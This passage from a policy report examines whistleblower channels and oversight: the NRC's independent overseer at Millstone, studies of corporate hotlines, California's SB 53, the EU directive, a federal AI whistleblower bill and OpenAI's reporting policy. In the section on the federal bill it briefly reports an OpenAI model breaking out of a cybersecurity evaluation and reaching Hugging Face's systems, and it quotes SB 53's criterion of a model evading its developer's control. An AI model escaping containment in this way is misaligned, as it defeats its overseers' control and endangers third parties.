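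3. The overseer had to write its own plan of work, which also needed the NRC's approval.
4. Once cleared for access, the overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site. They would audit the company's handling of concerns, investigate alleged retaliation and survey employees.
5. At least every quarter, the overseer had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time. The company had to answer each recommendation.
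6. The company had to meet the order's requirements before it restarted any reactor. Oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC.

The existing channels remained in place alongside the overseer. If an employee brought the overseer a safety concern, it first encouraged her to tell the company, and then to tell the NRC. If she would do neither, the overseer passed the concern to the NRC. It had to keep her identity from anyone who did not need to know it, but could not withhold her name from the NRC.

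The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants in December 1996. The NRC checked the team's CVs, interviewed each member by telephone, and asked both firms to certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent of the company. It gave final approval in August 1997. Little Harbor's staff read the concerns programme's case files, interviewed people who had used it, and sat in on its meetings.

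### The results before restart

Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them to cover every department. It rated Millstone on 12 features of a good safety culture, using a scale from red to green with three grades of yellow in between. A rating of red or the lowest yellow meant that the company was not ready to restart.

In its first findings, in July 1997, Little Harbor reported that the concerns programme was breaking its own rules and resolving cases inconsistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in it. By April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable on all four restart criteria. The company had answered all but four of Little Harbor's roughly 111 recommendations, although Little Harbor still wanted to examine 40 of the answers further. Of the programme's users whom Little Harbor contacted, 88 per cent said they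 would use it again. That was encouraging, but the survey left out anyone who had been too frightened to use the programme.

Callan reports these other measures:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concerns brought to the company | 96 (1996) | 199 (1997) |
| Allegations brought to the NRC | 71 (1996) | 74 (1997) |
| Staff of the concerns programme | 3–4 (before the order) | About 25 (April 1998) |
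| Employees' rating of their managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 (November 1996) | 5.80 (November 1997) |
| Groups or areas with a known problem | 33 (mid-1997) | 9 (March 1998) |

The NRC's staff saw no apparent problem with employees' willingness to take concerns to the company, because the company was receiving far more of them than the NRC was. The company also confirmed about 55 per cent of the concerns it received in both years, so the extra ones do not seem to have been frivolous. But the 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any American nuclear site that year. The last row is weaker evidence, because the company had stopped listing problems it caught early.

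Retaliation had not stopped either. In the summer of 1997 the company disciplined two contractors who worked on valves, then decided the discipline was wrong and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated that case and another in the training department. Afterwards the company created a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect.

An NRC team also checked Little Harbor's work by reading 18 case files. It reached similar conclusions, but it judged that Little Harbor's first quarterly report had too little detail and found that Little Harbor had not been formally tracking the company's answers. On 15 June 1998 the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it was running again in July, more than two years after it had shut down.

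### Why paying the overseer did not give the company control

Northeast nominated and paid Little Harbor, so Homewood and colleagues' worry that auditors may go easy on large clients applied here too. The contract partly addressed this by barring Little Harbor from any other work for the company until 12 months after the order ended, so a favourable report could not quickly earn it another job.

The company needed the NRC's approval for any replacement, so it could not dismiss Little Harbor for a harsh report and choose a gentler firm. Executives and the NRC received the findings at the same time, so executives could not ask for changes before the regulator saw them. Little Harbor also presented its results at nine public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998, so local residents could compare what it said with what they heard from plant workers.

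The most important protection was probably the threat to keep the reactors closed. At $500,000 a day for replacement power, a year's shutdown of one reactor would cost more than $180 million. The company also had engineering faults to correct, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the concerns programme. But the commissioners would read Little Harbor's verdict before voting on the restart, which gave executives a reason not to ignore it.

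The concerns programme itself never became independent of management. After a reorganisation in late 1997, its director reported through another executive to the vice president of operations. An employee panel monitored the programme, but the panel reported to the chief executive of the nuclear business. An engineer with a complaint about the vice president or the chief executive would still have needed to take it to Little Harbor or the NRC.

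### After the supervision ended

In January 1999 William Travers, Callan's successor, recommended ending the order (*Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, Travers, 1999). He wrote that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months and that the improvements had lasted. He also acknowledged "some fragility" in the programmes while management was being reorganised.

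The company promised to keep hiring Little Harbor for occasional audits, which meant removing the contract's 12-month ban on later work for the company. NRC staff had no objection, and several local people wanted Little Harbor to stay. But the ban was meant to keep Little Harbor from hoping for such work, and the company announced its plan before the commissioners had decided whether to end the supervision. Travers found no sign that this had softened Little Harbor's reports. A regulator designing a similar contract could still make the ban impossible to waive.

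According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), four of the five commissioners voted in January and February to close the order, and the Commission issued its decision on 9 March. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, dissented in part. She pointed out that the staff's case for ending supervision relied partly on future audits that the company would no longer have to commission, and she wanted a modified order or a licence condition to require them. Her argument was sound, because the audits would give little protection against management if management could cancel them.

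The concerns programme outlasted the order. Dominion Energy's *Employee Concerns Program Specialist*, a job advertisement online in 2026, is for a post in the programme at Millstone. The advertisement does not show whether employees trust the programme.

### Do internal hotlines work?

The doubling of concerns at Millstone could have reflected greater trust in the channel or more problems at the plant. The same ambiguity arises at any company with a hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined this ambiguity using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells such systems. Stubben and Welch compared the number of reports at each company with its later fines and lawsuits, using regressions to adjust for other differences between companies.

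Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) is the researchers' own summary of an earlier version of the study. In that version, an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely companies differ) in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4 per cent less in settlements. The researchers found no link between use of the system and the number of reports to outside regulators.

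This is good evidence against treating a lack of reports as success. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says that many executive teams told compliance officers their goal was zero reports, which a company can achieve by not telling staff that the hotline exists. But the study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws.

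The study also cannot show whether a hotline is independent. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting. A company could handle these well and still suppress a complaint about its chief executive. The researchers could not have detected this because they could not read the reports or see who was accused. Fewer lawsuits could also mean that some companies used early warnings to keep complaints quiet.

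In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes tested hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four enquiries each about supposed misconduct, including bribery and harassment. At a fifth of the companies, he ran into an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line or a bounced email. About 10 per cent did not reply in good time. His working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), notes that regulators had not usually checked whether company hotlines worked, which they could do by ringing them.

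More than 90 per cent of the companies in that paper used an outside firm to run the hotline, so hiring a contractor is ordinary practice. It does not reproduce the Millstone arrangement, because the contractor normally passes reports to the company, and no regulator has to approve the contractor or read its findings.

A reply to a report also doesn't prove that anyone investigated it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, where staff called the hotline more than seven times over two years about the same theft scheme. The company lost over $100,000, and might have lost only $7,000 if it had investigated the first call.

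### AI developers without a licence

No American regulator licenses the training or release of AI models, but a developer could still copy much of the Millstone order by contract. It could hire an overseer with no previous ties to the company, give the overseer no other work, and allow it access to staff and complaint files. The contract could also require the overseer to send each report to management and an outside body at the same time.

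If this overseer found that a manager had removed a tester from a project for reporting a bad result, the developer could still release the model on schedule and decline to renew the overseer's contract. Its board could promise to hold releases until the overseer is satisfied, but could vote to drop that promise when a competitor gets ahead. A large customer or an insurer might refuse to deal with the developer without a clean report, a penalty the board could not waive. That would help only if the customer cared more about the report than about getting the new model early.

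A licence alone would not be enough. The NRC had one to enforce throughout the years when Millstone mistreated its staff, and according to Time, documents that Galatis found suggested that NRC officials had known about the fuel since at least 1987. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) names Davis-Besse in Ohio as another licensed plant where a climate of fear contributed to severe safety problems. Supervision also took a lot of staff time at the NRC, which planned to assign about 30 people to a special office for Northeast's Connecticut plants for 18 to 24 months.

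The timing also favoured the NRC. Millstone's reactors were already closed, so the company had to persuade the commissioners to let it restart them. An AI developer's models are usually in use while staff argue about them, so an overseer would have to persuade somebody to take them out of use.

Galatis had another advantage that an engineer at an AI developer would lack. He could compare the heat going into the pool with a limit in the plant's safety documents, and Northeast needed the NRC's permission to change the terms of its licence. The agency granted that permission too easily in 1995, but the requirement gave Galatis a chance to object. When a developer writes its own safety framework, its managers can change the limit before anyone outside knows that an engineer has complained.

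## What the law requires of reporting channels: California and the European Union

Since 2002, American law has required companies with listed shares to run a reporting channel, but only for complaints about accounting and auditing. Congress created this duty in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that it had hidden its debts. The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, must set up procedures for handling these complaints and let employees submit them confidentially and anonymously.

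The committee's members must be independent and may take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. They can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense, so an executive cannot block an investigation of himself by refusing to fund it. But the committee may let the company's own lawyers read complaints first. The section also does not cover an engineer's concern that a model is dangerous, and it does not apply to developers without listed shares.

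### Employees who only tell their managers

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He said the company fired him for it soon afterwards. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives dismissed whistleblowers double back pay and lets them go directly to federal court.

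In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect Somers, who had reported only internally, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. Under the ruling, an employee who reports to her company first has weaker protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

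Both Acts mainly concern fraud and breaches of securities law, and most dangers from AI are neither. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that no single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

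### Who and what California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the state's protections for AI staff. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and must also run an internal reporting channel.

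A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies. A colleague in sales probably does not, even if both saw the same alarming email, and neither does a contractor. Such definitions can decide many cases. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company.

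Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
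- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is so high that an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in might not have met it unless she had reason to expect something far worse. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the proposed federal law partly for this reason.

Covered employees may also report that the developer has violated SB 53, even if the danger is small. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework, so breaking it is now illegal in California. For the largest developers, this mostly closes the gap that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified. Managers can still rewrite the framework, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

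Employees outside the covered group can report a violation of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 gives them no specific protection for reporting a danger that does not violate any law.

A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The list does not include journalists, and it might not include a compliance lawyer who runs the company's hotline if she is neither the employee's superior nor responsible for safety incidents. This is careless drafting, though a court would probably be reluctant to leave people unprotected for using a channel that the same section requires.

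### A report that accuses a director

Suppose the engineer in the earlier hotline example works at a large developer in California. She accuses her chief executive of releasing a model before its tests were finished. The chief executive also sits on the board, and the general counsel still runs the hotline.

On 10 January she files an anonymous report through a web form. Because she tests models, she is a covered employee, and the law requires "a reasonable internal process" that she can use anonymously. She needs only a good-faith belief that what she knows indicates a danger or a violation. The lawyer who receives the report cannot properly close it as outside the hotline's scope, because a breach of the framework is a violation.

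By 10 February the company has to update her on the state of its investigation and what it has done in response. The system therefore needs a way to message someone the company cannot identify, perhaps through a case number and password. An update that the investigation is continuing would probably be enough, since the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

The company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, in this case by the end of March. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The other directors therefore learn of the complaint without relying on the chief executive, which is an improvement on the hotline described earlier. But by then the model may have been in use for more than two months.

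The exception is also limited. It removes the company's duty to show the report to an accused chief executive, but it does not forbid anyone from showing it to him. The general counsel could still tell him about it, or assign the investigation to someone the chief executive can dismiss. The exception would not apply if the accused were a powerful head of research who was neither an officer nor a director.

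If the engineer does not trust the process, she can go to the Attorney General or use the state's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General may pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. He can also sue the developer for breaking its framework, but the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the "large" category.

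If the company works out who she is and fires her, she first has to show that her report was a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, so she might keep her salary and her access to colleagues during a long lawsuit. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers, and she keeps any remedies she has under other laws.

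SB 53's penalty clause does not list failure to provide a channel among the breaches for which the Attorney General can seek a fine. An employee might sue over a missing or useless channel, but she would have to come forward, and an anonymous channel is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with protecting internal reports, making companies post employees' rights at work, and recognising that staff need a secure channel. The posting rule matters because employees can't use their right to go to the Attorney General if they don't know they have it. From 2027 the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports reviewed, which may show whether anyone uses the law.

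### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to far more companies. It obliges member states to make private employers with at least 50 workers set up an internal reporting channel. The employer must designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of doing so, tell the worker what it has done or plans to do and why.

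The directive's preamble suggests that "impartial" means something looser than independent. It accepts that in a smaller company the recipient could be the head of human resources or a legal officer, if that person can report directly to the head of the organisation. A court might well decide that a lawyer could not impartially investigate the chief executive who appraises her. But the worker would have to argue the point case by case, whereas a union fails the British test simply by being exposed to pressure from management.

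The preamble also allows outsiders, including lawyers, auditors and trade union representatives, to receive reports. A company could therefore choose its employees' union to receive them, but it is not required to.

California's law is stronger on anonymity, because the directive leaves member states to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Under the directive, only staff authorised to handle a report may know the worker's name, unless she agrees otherwise or the law requires disclosure. The directive protects more people than California's law does, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. If a worker suffers harm after reporting, the directive presumes that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves otherwise.

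In the European Union, workers may report to a public authority without telling the company first. Member states must encourage internal reporting where it could work and the worker does not fear retaliation, but they cannot make it compulsory. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

Unlike SB 53, the directive protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may speak publicly if she has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that the public interest faces an imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authority is unlikely to handle her report properly, for instance because it is colluding with the company. A researcher who thinks a dangerous model is days from release could plausibly rely on the imminent-danger rule, but she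 would be taking a considerable risk, because a judge might later decide that her belief was unreasonable.

### The link to the AI Act

The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, so a report of a danger is protected only if it concerns such a breach. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger will often be a breach that staff can report.

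The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those companies, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can use it to send encrypted, anonymous reports of suspected breaches and to exchange messages with the office afterwards. For roughly the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act alone. According to Gitau and colleagues, the tool was the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Two of them advised on it, so they know it well but are not neutral.

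The tool is independent of developers' managers because a public authority runs it, and its staff can understand technical evidence. The AI Office can also fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, so a report can have some effect even if the company's own channel has failed.

Protection from dismissal is harder to extend to staff outside the EU. An engineer in a developer's Dublin office who sends evidence to the AI Office can rely on Irish law, which implements the directive. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same evidence, but would probably need American law to get her job back if the company fired her. Britain left the EU before the deadline for applying the directive, so Google DeepMind's London staff rely on British protected-disclosure law.

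### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. It would also protect those who report only to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to act, so the rule under which Somers lost would not apply.

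Workers could report violations of federal law involving AI, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". A dismissed worker would complain to the Labor Department and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

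The phrase about failing to respond is the bill's worst flaw. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, recommend deleting the phrase. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as evidence that she was not protected. The phrase might also discourage her from going straight to a regulator, since a company can hardly have failed to respond to a danger it has not yet heard about.

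They also note that the bill leaves out breaches of state law. An employee who told Congress that her company had broken its safety framework, in violation of SB 53, would also have to show a federal violation or a danger to be protected. Researchers at outside organisations that test models could be left out too, because many work through partnerships and have no contract of their own with the developer.

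Double back pay could be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures putting median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, doubling a year's back pay would give an engineer roughly what she had expected to earn that year, and nothing for shares due to her later. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

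The bill has made slow progress. The U.S. Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that it was still pending in November. The defence bill was not final at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters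 will have to start again.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and adds no whistleblower protection. The state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Workers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which is separate from the state's newer frontier AI law, has also covered substantial and specific dangers since 2025.

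Congress may override some of these state laws. A House package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues write that by November Trahan was reworking the main safety bill to override only less stringent state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 without copying its employee provisions, covered employees could lose the only American channel designed for them.

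### A channel, or an independent recipient

| Law | Must the company have a channel? | Who handles reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | Yes, for accounting complaints at listed companies | Independent directors set the procedure |
| SB 53 | Yes, at large frontier developers | Anyone the company chooses |
| EU directive | Yes, at companies with 50 or more workers | An impartial person or department, who may be on the staff |
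| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No | Anyone the company chooses, if it has a channel |

There is a reasonable case for letting companies design their own channels. A procedure that suits Google may not suit a developer that has grown from a few hundred staff to several thousand in a few years. An independent director may not understand a report about how a model behaved in testing, while a safety researcher at the company would quickly see the problem. Reports may also contain details that would help an attacker, which is a reason to limit who reads them. And if staff can go to the Attorney General or the AI Office, they do not have to use a bad internal channel.

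These are good reasons to leave the software, staffing and technical review to the company, but they do not justify letting executives choose who hears accusations against executives. Millstone's managers were free for years to improve their concerns programme, and had recommendations from several studies to do so, before the regulator forced them to. Audit committees have worked under independence rules for more than twenty years. They bring in accountants to explain what they do not understand, and a director could bring in a machine-learning expert under the same duty of confidentiality.

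SB 53 does not require developers to publish their procedures, though OpenAI has published its own, so an applicant usually cannot compare two companies' channels before taking a job. Competition for staff is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The external route is also less of a safeguard for people who try the internal one first, as half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers did. By the time they give up on the internal route, the accused executive may know about the complaint and the model may already be on sale.

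California could fix much of this with a short amendment. Under it, any report accusing an officer or director would go to a director who is not an employee of the company, and nobody could show it to the accused until an outside investigator had secured the evidence. If the founder controls enough votes to remove that director, the report would also have to go to the Attorney General.

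## OpenAI: from exit agreements to a published reporting policy

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. It told staff almost nothing more. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, cites later reporting that some directors felt Altman had disclosed too little about his investments in other start-ups for them to see how he might profit from OpenAI's deals.

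By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which they said had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

One can read the letter as free collective voice. Staff organised it over a weekend without a union, most of them could easily have found work elsewhere, and the directors had given them little reason to accept a decision that might wreck the company. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, also signed it.

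But the signers also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt while Altman was out. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale. The letter also listed its signers by name, so colleagues could see who was missing, and few people would have wanted to be among the last seventy if Altman came back.

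Many employees would probably have signed even if they had owned no shares. A secret ballot would have shown the effect of peer pressure, but not of the share sale. The staff were siding with their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board that supervised him, so the letter is not evidence that they could oppose him. It may have made opposing him harder, because Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and any director who receives a complaint about him knows that the staff backed him last time.

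### The exit agreements

According to The Information, it became public in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company, to keep their vested equity. Vested equity is shares that an employee has already earned, so anyone who refused risked losing past pay. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* adds that this equity could be worth far more than an employee's salary, and that people who signed could reportedly still lose it if they later broke the agreement.

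A hypothetical researcher earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in vested equity, roughly the amount that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. She resigns because she thinks managers are rushing safety tests. She must then either give up the right to criticise the company in public or risk losing the equity, which is worth more than six years' salary. If she signs, her colleagues see a safety researcher leave quietly and cannot tell whether she was content or had given up her right to complain.

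Altman wrote on 18 May that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI would change it. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take back theirs, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. That July it confirmed that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, as ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands* reports.

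The fact that OpenAI had never used this power is a weak defence. The power gave departing employees a reason to stay quiet, and if they all did, the company would never need to use it. The British test of union independence treats an employer's unused powers the same way.

In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, the stock market regulator. According to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*, their seven-page letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements with staff broke the SEC's rules in four ways:

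- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

If the allegations were right, the agreements could have discouraged staff from going to regulators as well as the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. That may be true, but an employee deciding whether to call the SEC would probably go by the wording of her contract, since she could only guess at the company's intentions.

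### From three pages to thirteen

In April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI had opened its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. The policy was three pages long, and the channels ran through the legal team. Transformer called this a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would have to respond on the company's behalf.

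OpenAI published a 13-page revised policy, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), on 12 January 2026. It gives the Compliance team the central role and covers employees, contractors and interns. It sets out separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns.

Suppose a researcher reports that her team leader deliberately left a failed test out of a safety report. An intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, so her report would go through these steps:

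1. She can tell her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns the case, typically to Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
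4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action".
5. Barring extenuating circumstances, the company updates the researcher within 30 days of her report, and it tells her when it has resolved the matter. In some cases, such as those about harassment or retaliation, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

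In the fourth step, "alignment" means that a manager helps decide the consequences. This is normal, because someone with authority over the team leader has to impose any discipline. But the team leader may have left out the test because that same manager wanted the launch to go ahead. The policy describes a conflict check before the company assigns the case, but none at this later point.

The procedure is different if the researcher thinks a model is dangerous but doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. OpenAI prefers her to raise this in ordinary research and launch meetings, where people know the background. If that fails, or if she feels uncomfortable doing so, she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews her concern with subject experts.

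In the review, Compliance and the experts consider whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If they think so, they can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take it no further. Otherwise Compliance may pass it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of releases) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy expressly says that this process is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review and promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the researcher when it is over.

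Such a limited review makes sense because a compliance officer usually can't judge whether a test for help with biological weapons was difficult enough, but can find out whether the people who approved the model had seen the result. The drawback is that the officer can end the review after confirming that those people were well informed, even if their decision was reckless.

The procedure a report enters therefore matters a lot, but the categories overlap. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern. It also defines misconduct as conduct that violates law or company policy, and breaking a published framework is now illegal in California. A report that someone skipped a required test could lead to a formal investigation or to a conversation between Compliance and some experts. An employee who wants an investigation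 would probably do better to name the rule she thinks someone broke.

### A complaint about the chief executive

The engineer in the earlier hotline example reported that her chief executive had ordered a release before staff had finished the tests. If she worked at OpenAI, she could report this anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. OpenAI promises that it cannot identify people from the line's metadata (the technical traces that a message leaves), but her colleagues might still guess who she was.

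If her complaint were handled as a misconduct report, the conflict check would be a problem, because Compliance, Employee Relations, Legal and Security all belong to a company that the accused person runs. The policy does not cover the case where every possible investigator has this conflict. Compliance could hire an outside law firm and send the report to the Audit Committee, and a careful compliance officer surely would, but the policy provides only that the company "may" notify that committee.

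If an insider did investigate, the findings would go to the appropriate manager. A chief executive's only manager is the board, so the directors ought to decide on any discipline. The policy does not say this, although it would have been easy to include.

The safety procedure suits her complaint even less. A chief executive is normally one of the right people to decide on a release. If he knew the tests were unfinished and went ahead anyway, Compliance could truthfully report that the right person had decided with the relevant information. The Safety and Security Committee could still help, because it can delay a release and Altman has not sat on it since September 2024. But Compliance decides whether the concern reaches the committee, and the policy gives the engineer no direct route to it.

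California requires quarterly reports to directors, so the board should eventually hear of a complaint that the law covers, but the engineer does not have to wait for that. In its policy, OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company, links to the California Attorney General's hotline, and mentions potentially catastrophic safety issues as something to report there. This is a large improvement on the agreements described in the SEC complaint, and it is probably the most useful part of the policy for a complaint about the chief executive.

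### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revision significantly or partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It welcomed Compliance's larger role, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines, and called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

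That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because when AIWI wrote its assessment in January 2026, Anthropic was the only other frontier developer that had published a policy of this kind. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not. The count of eight also includes partial answers, such as Compliance's new role in response to the complaint about the legal team.

AIWI found these gaps:

- **Independence.** The policy does not make clear how far Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and executives.
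- **Appeals.** An employee who disagrees with an outcome has no described way to appeal or to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee.
- **Enforceability.** Nothing in the policy makes the promise of no retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI describes no measures of how well the system works and no regular reports on its use to the board, staff or public.

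The policy also leaves out several of California's requirements, such as monthly updates during an investigation. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may follow them anyway, but an employee deciding whether to use the channel cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

Some of AIWI's reasoning is questionable. It notes that OpenAI lets anyone use the anonymous channel, and suggests that the company may regard all employees as "covered" by California's protections for AI staff. That seems generous, since a company can open a hotline to everyone without conceding that they all have the same legal rights. AIWI also cites research that found that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If most people report internally first, they would make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than reporting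 externally.

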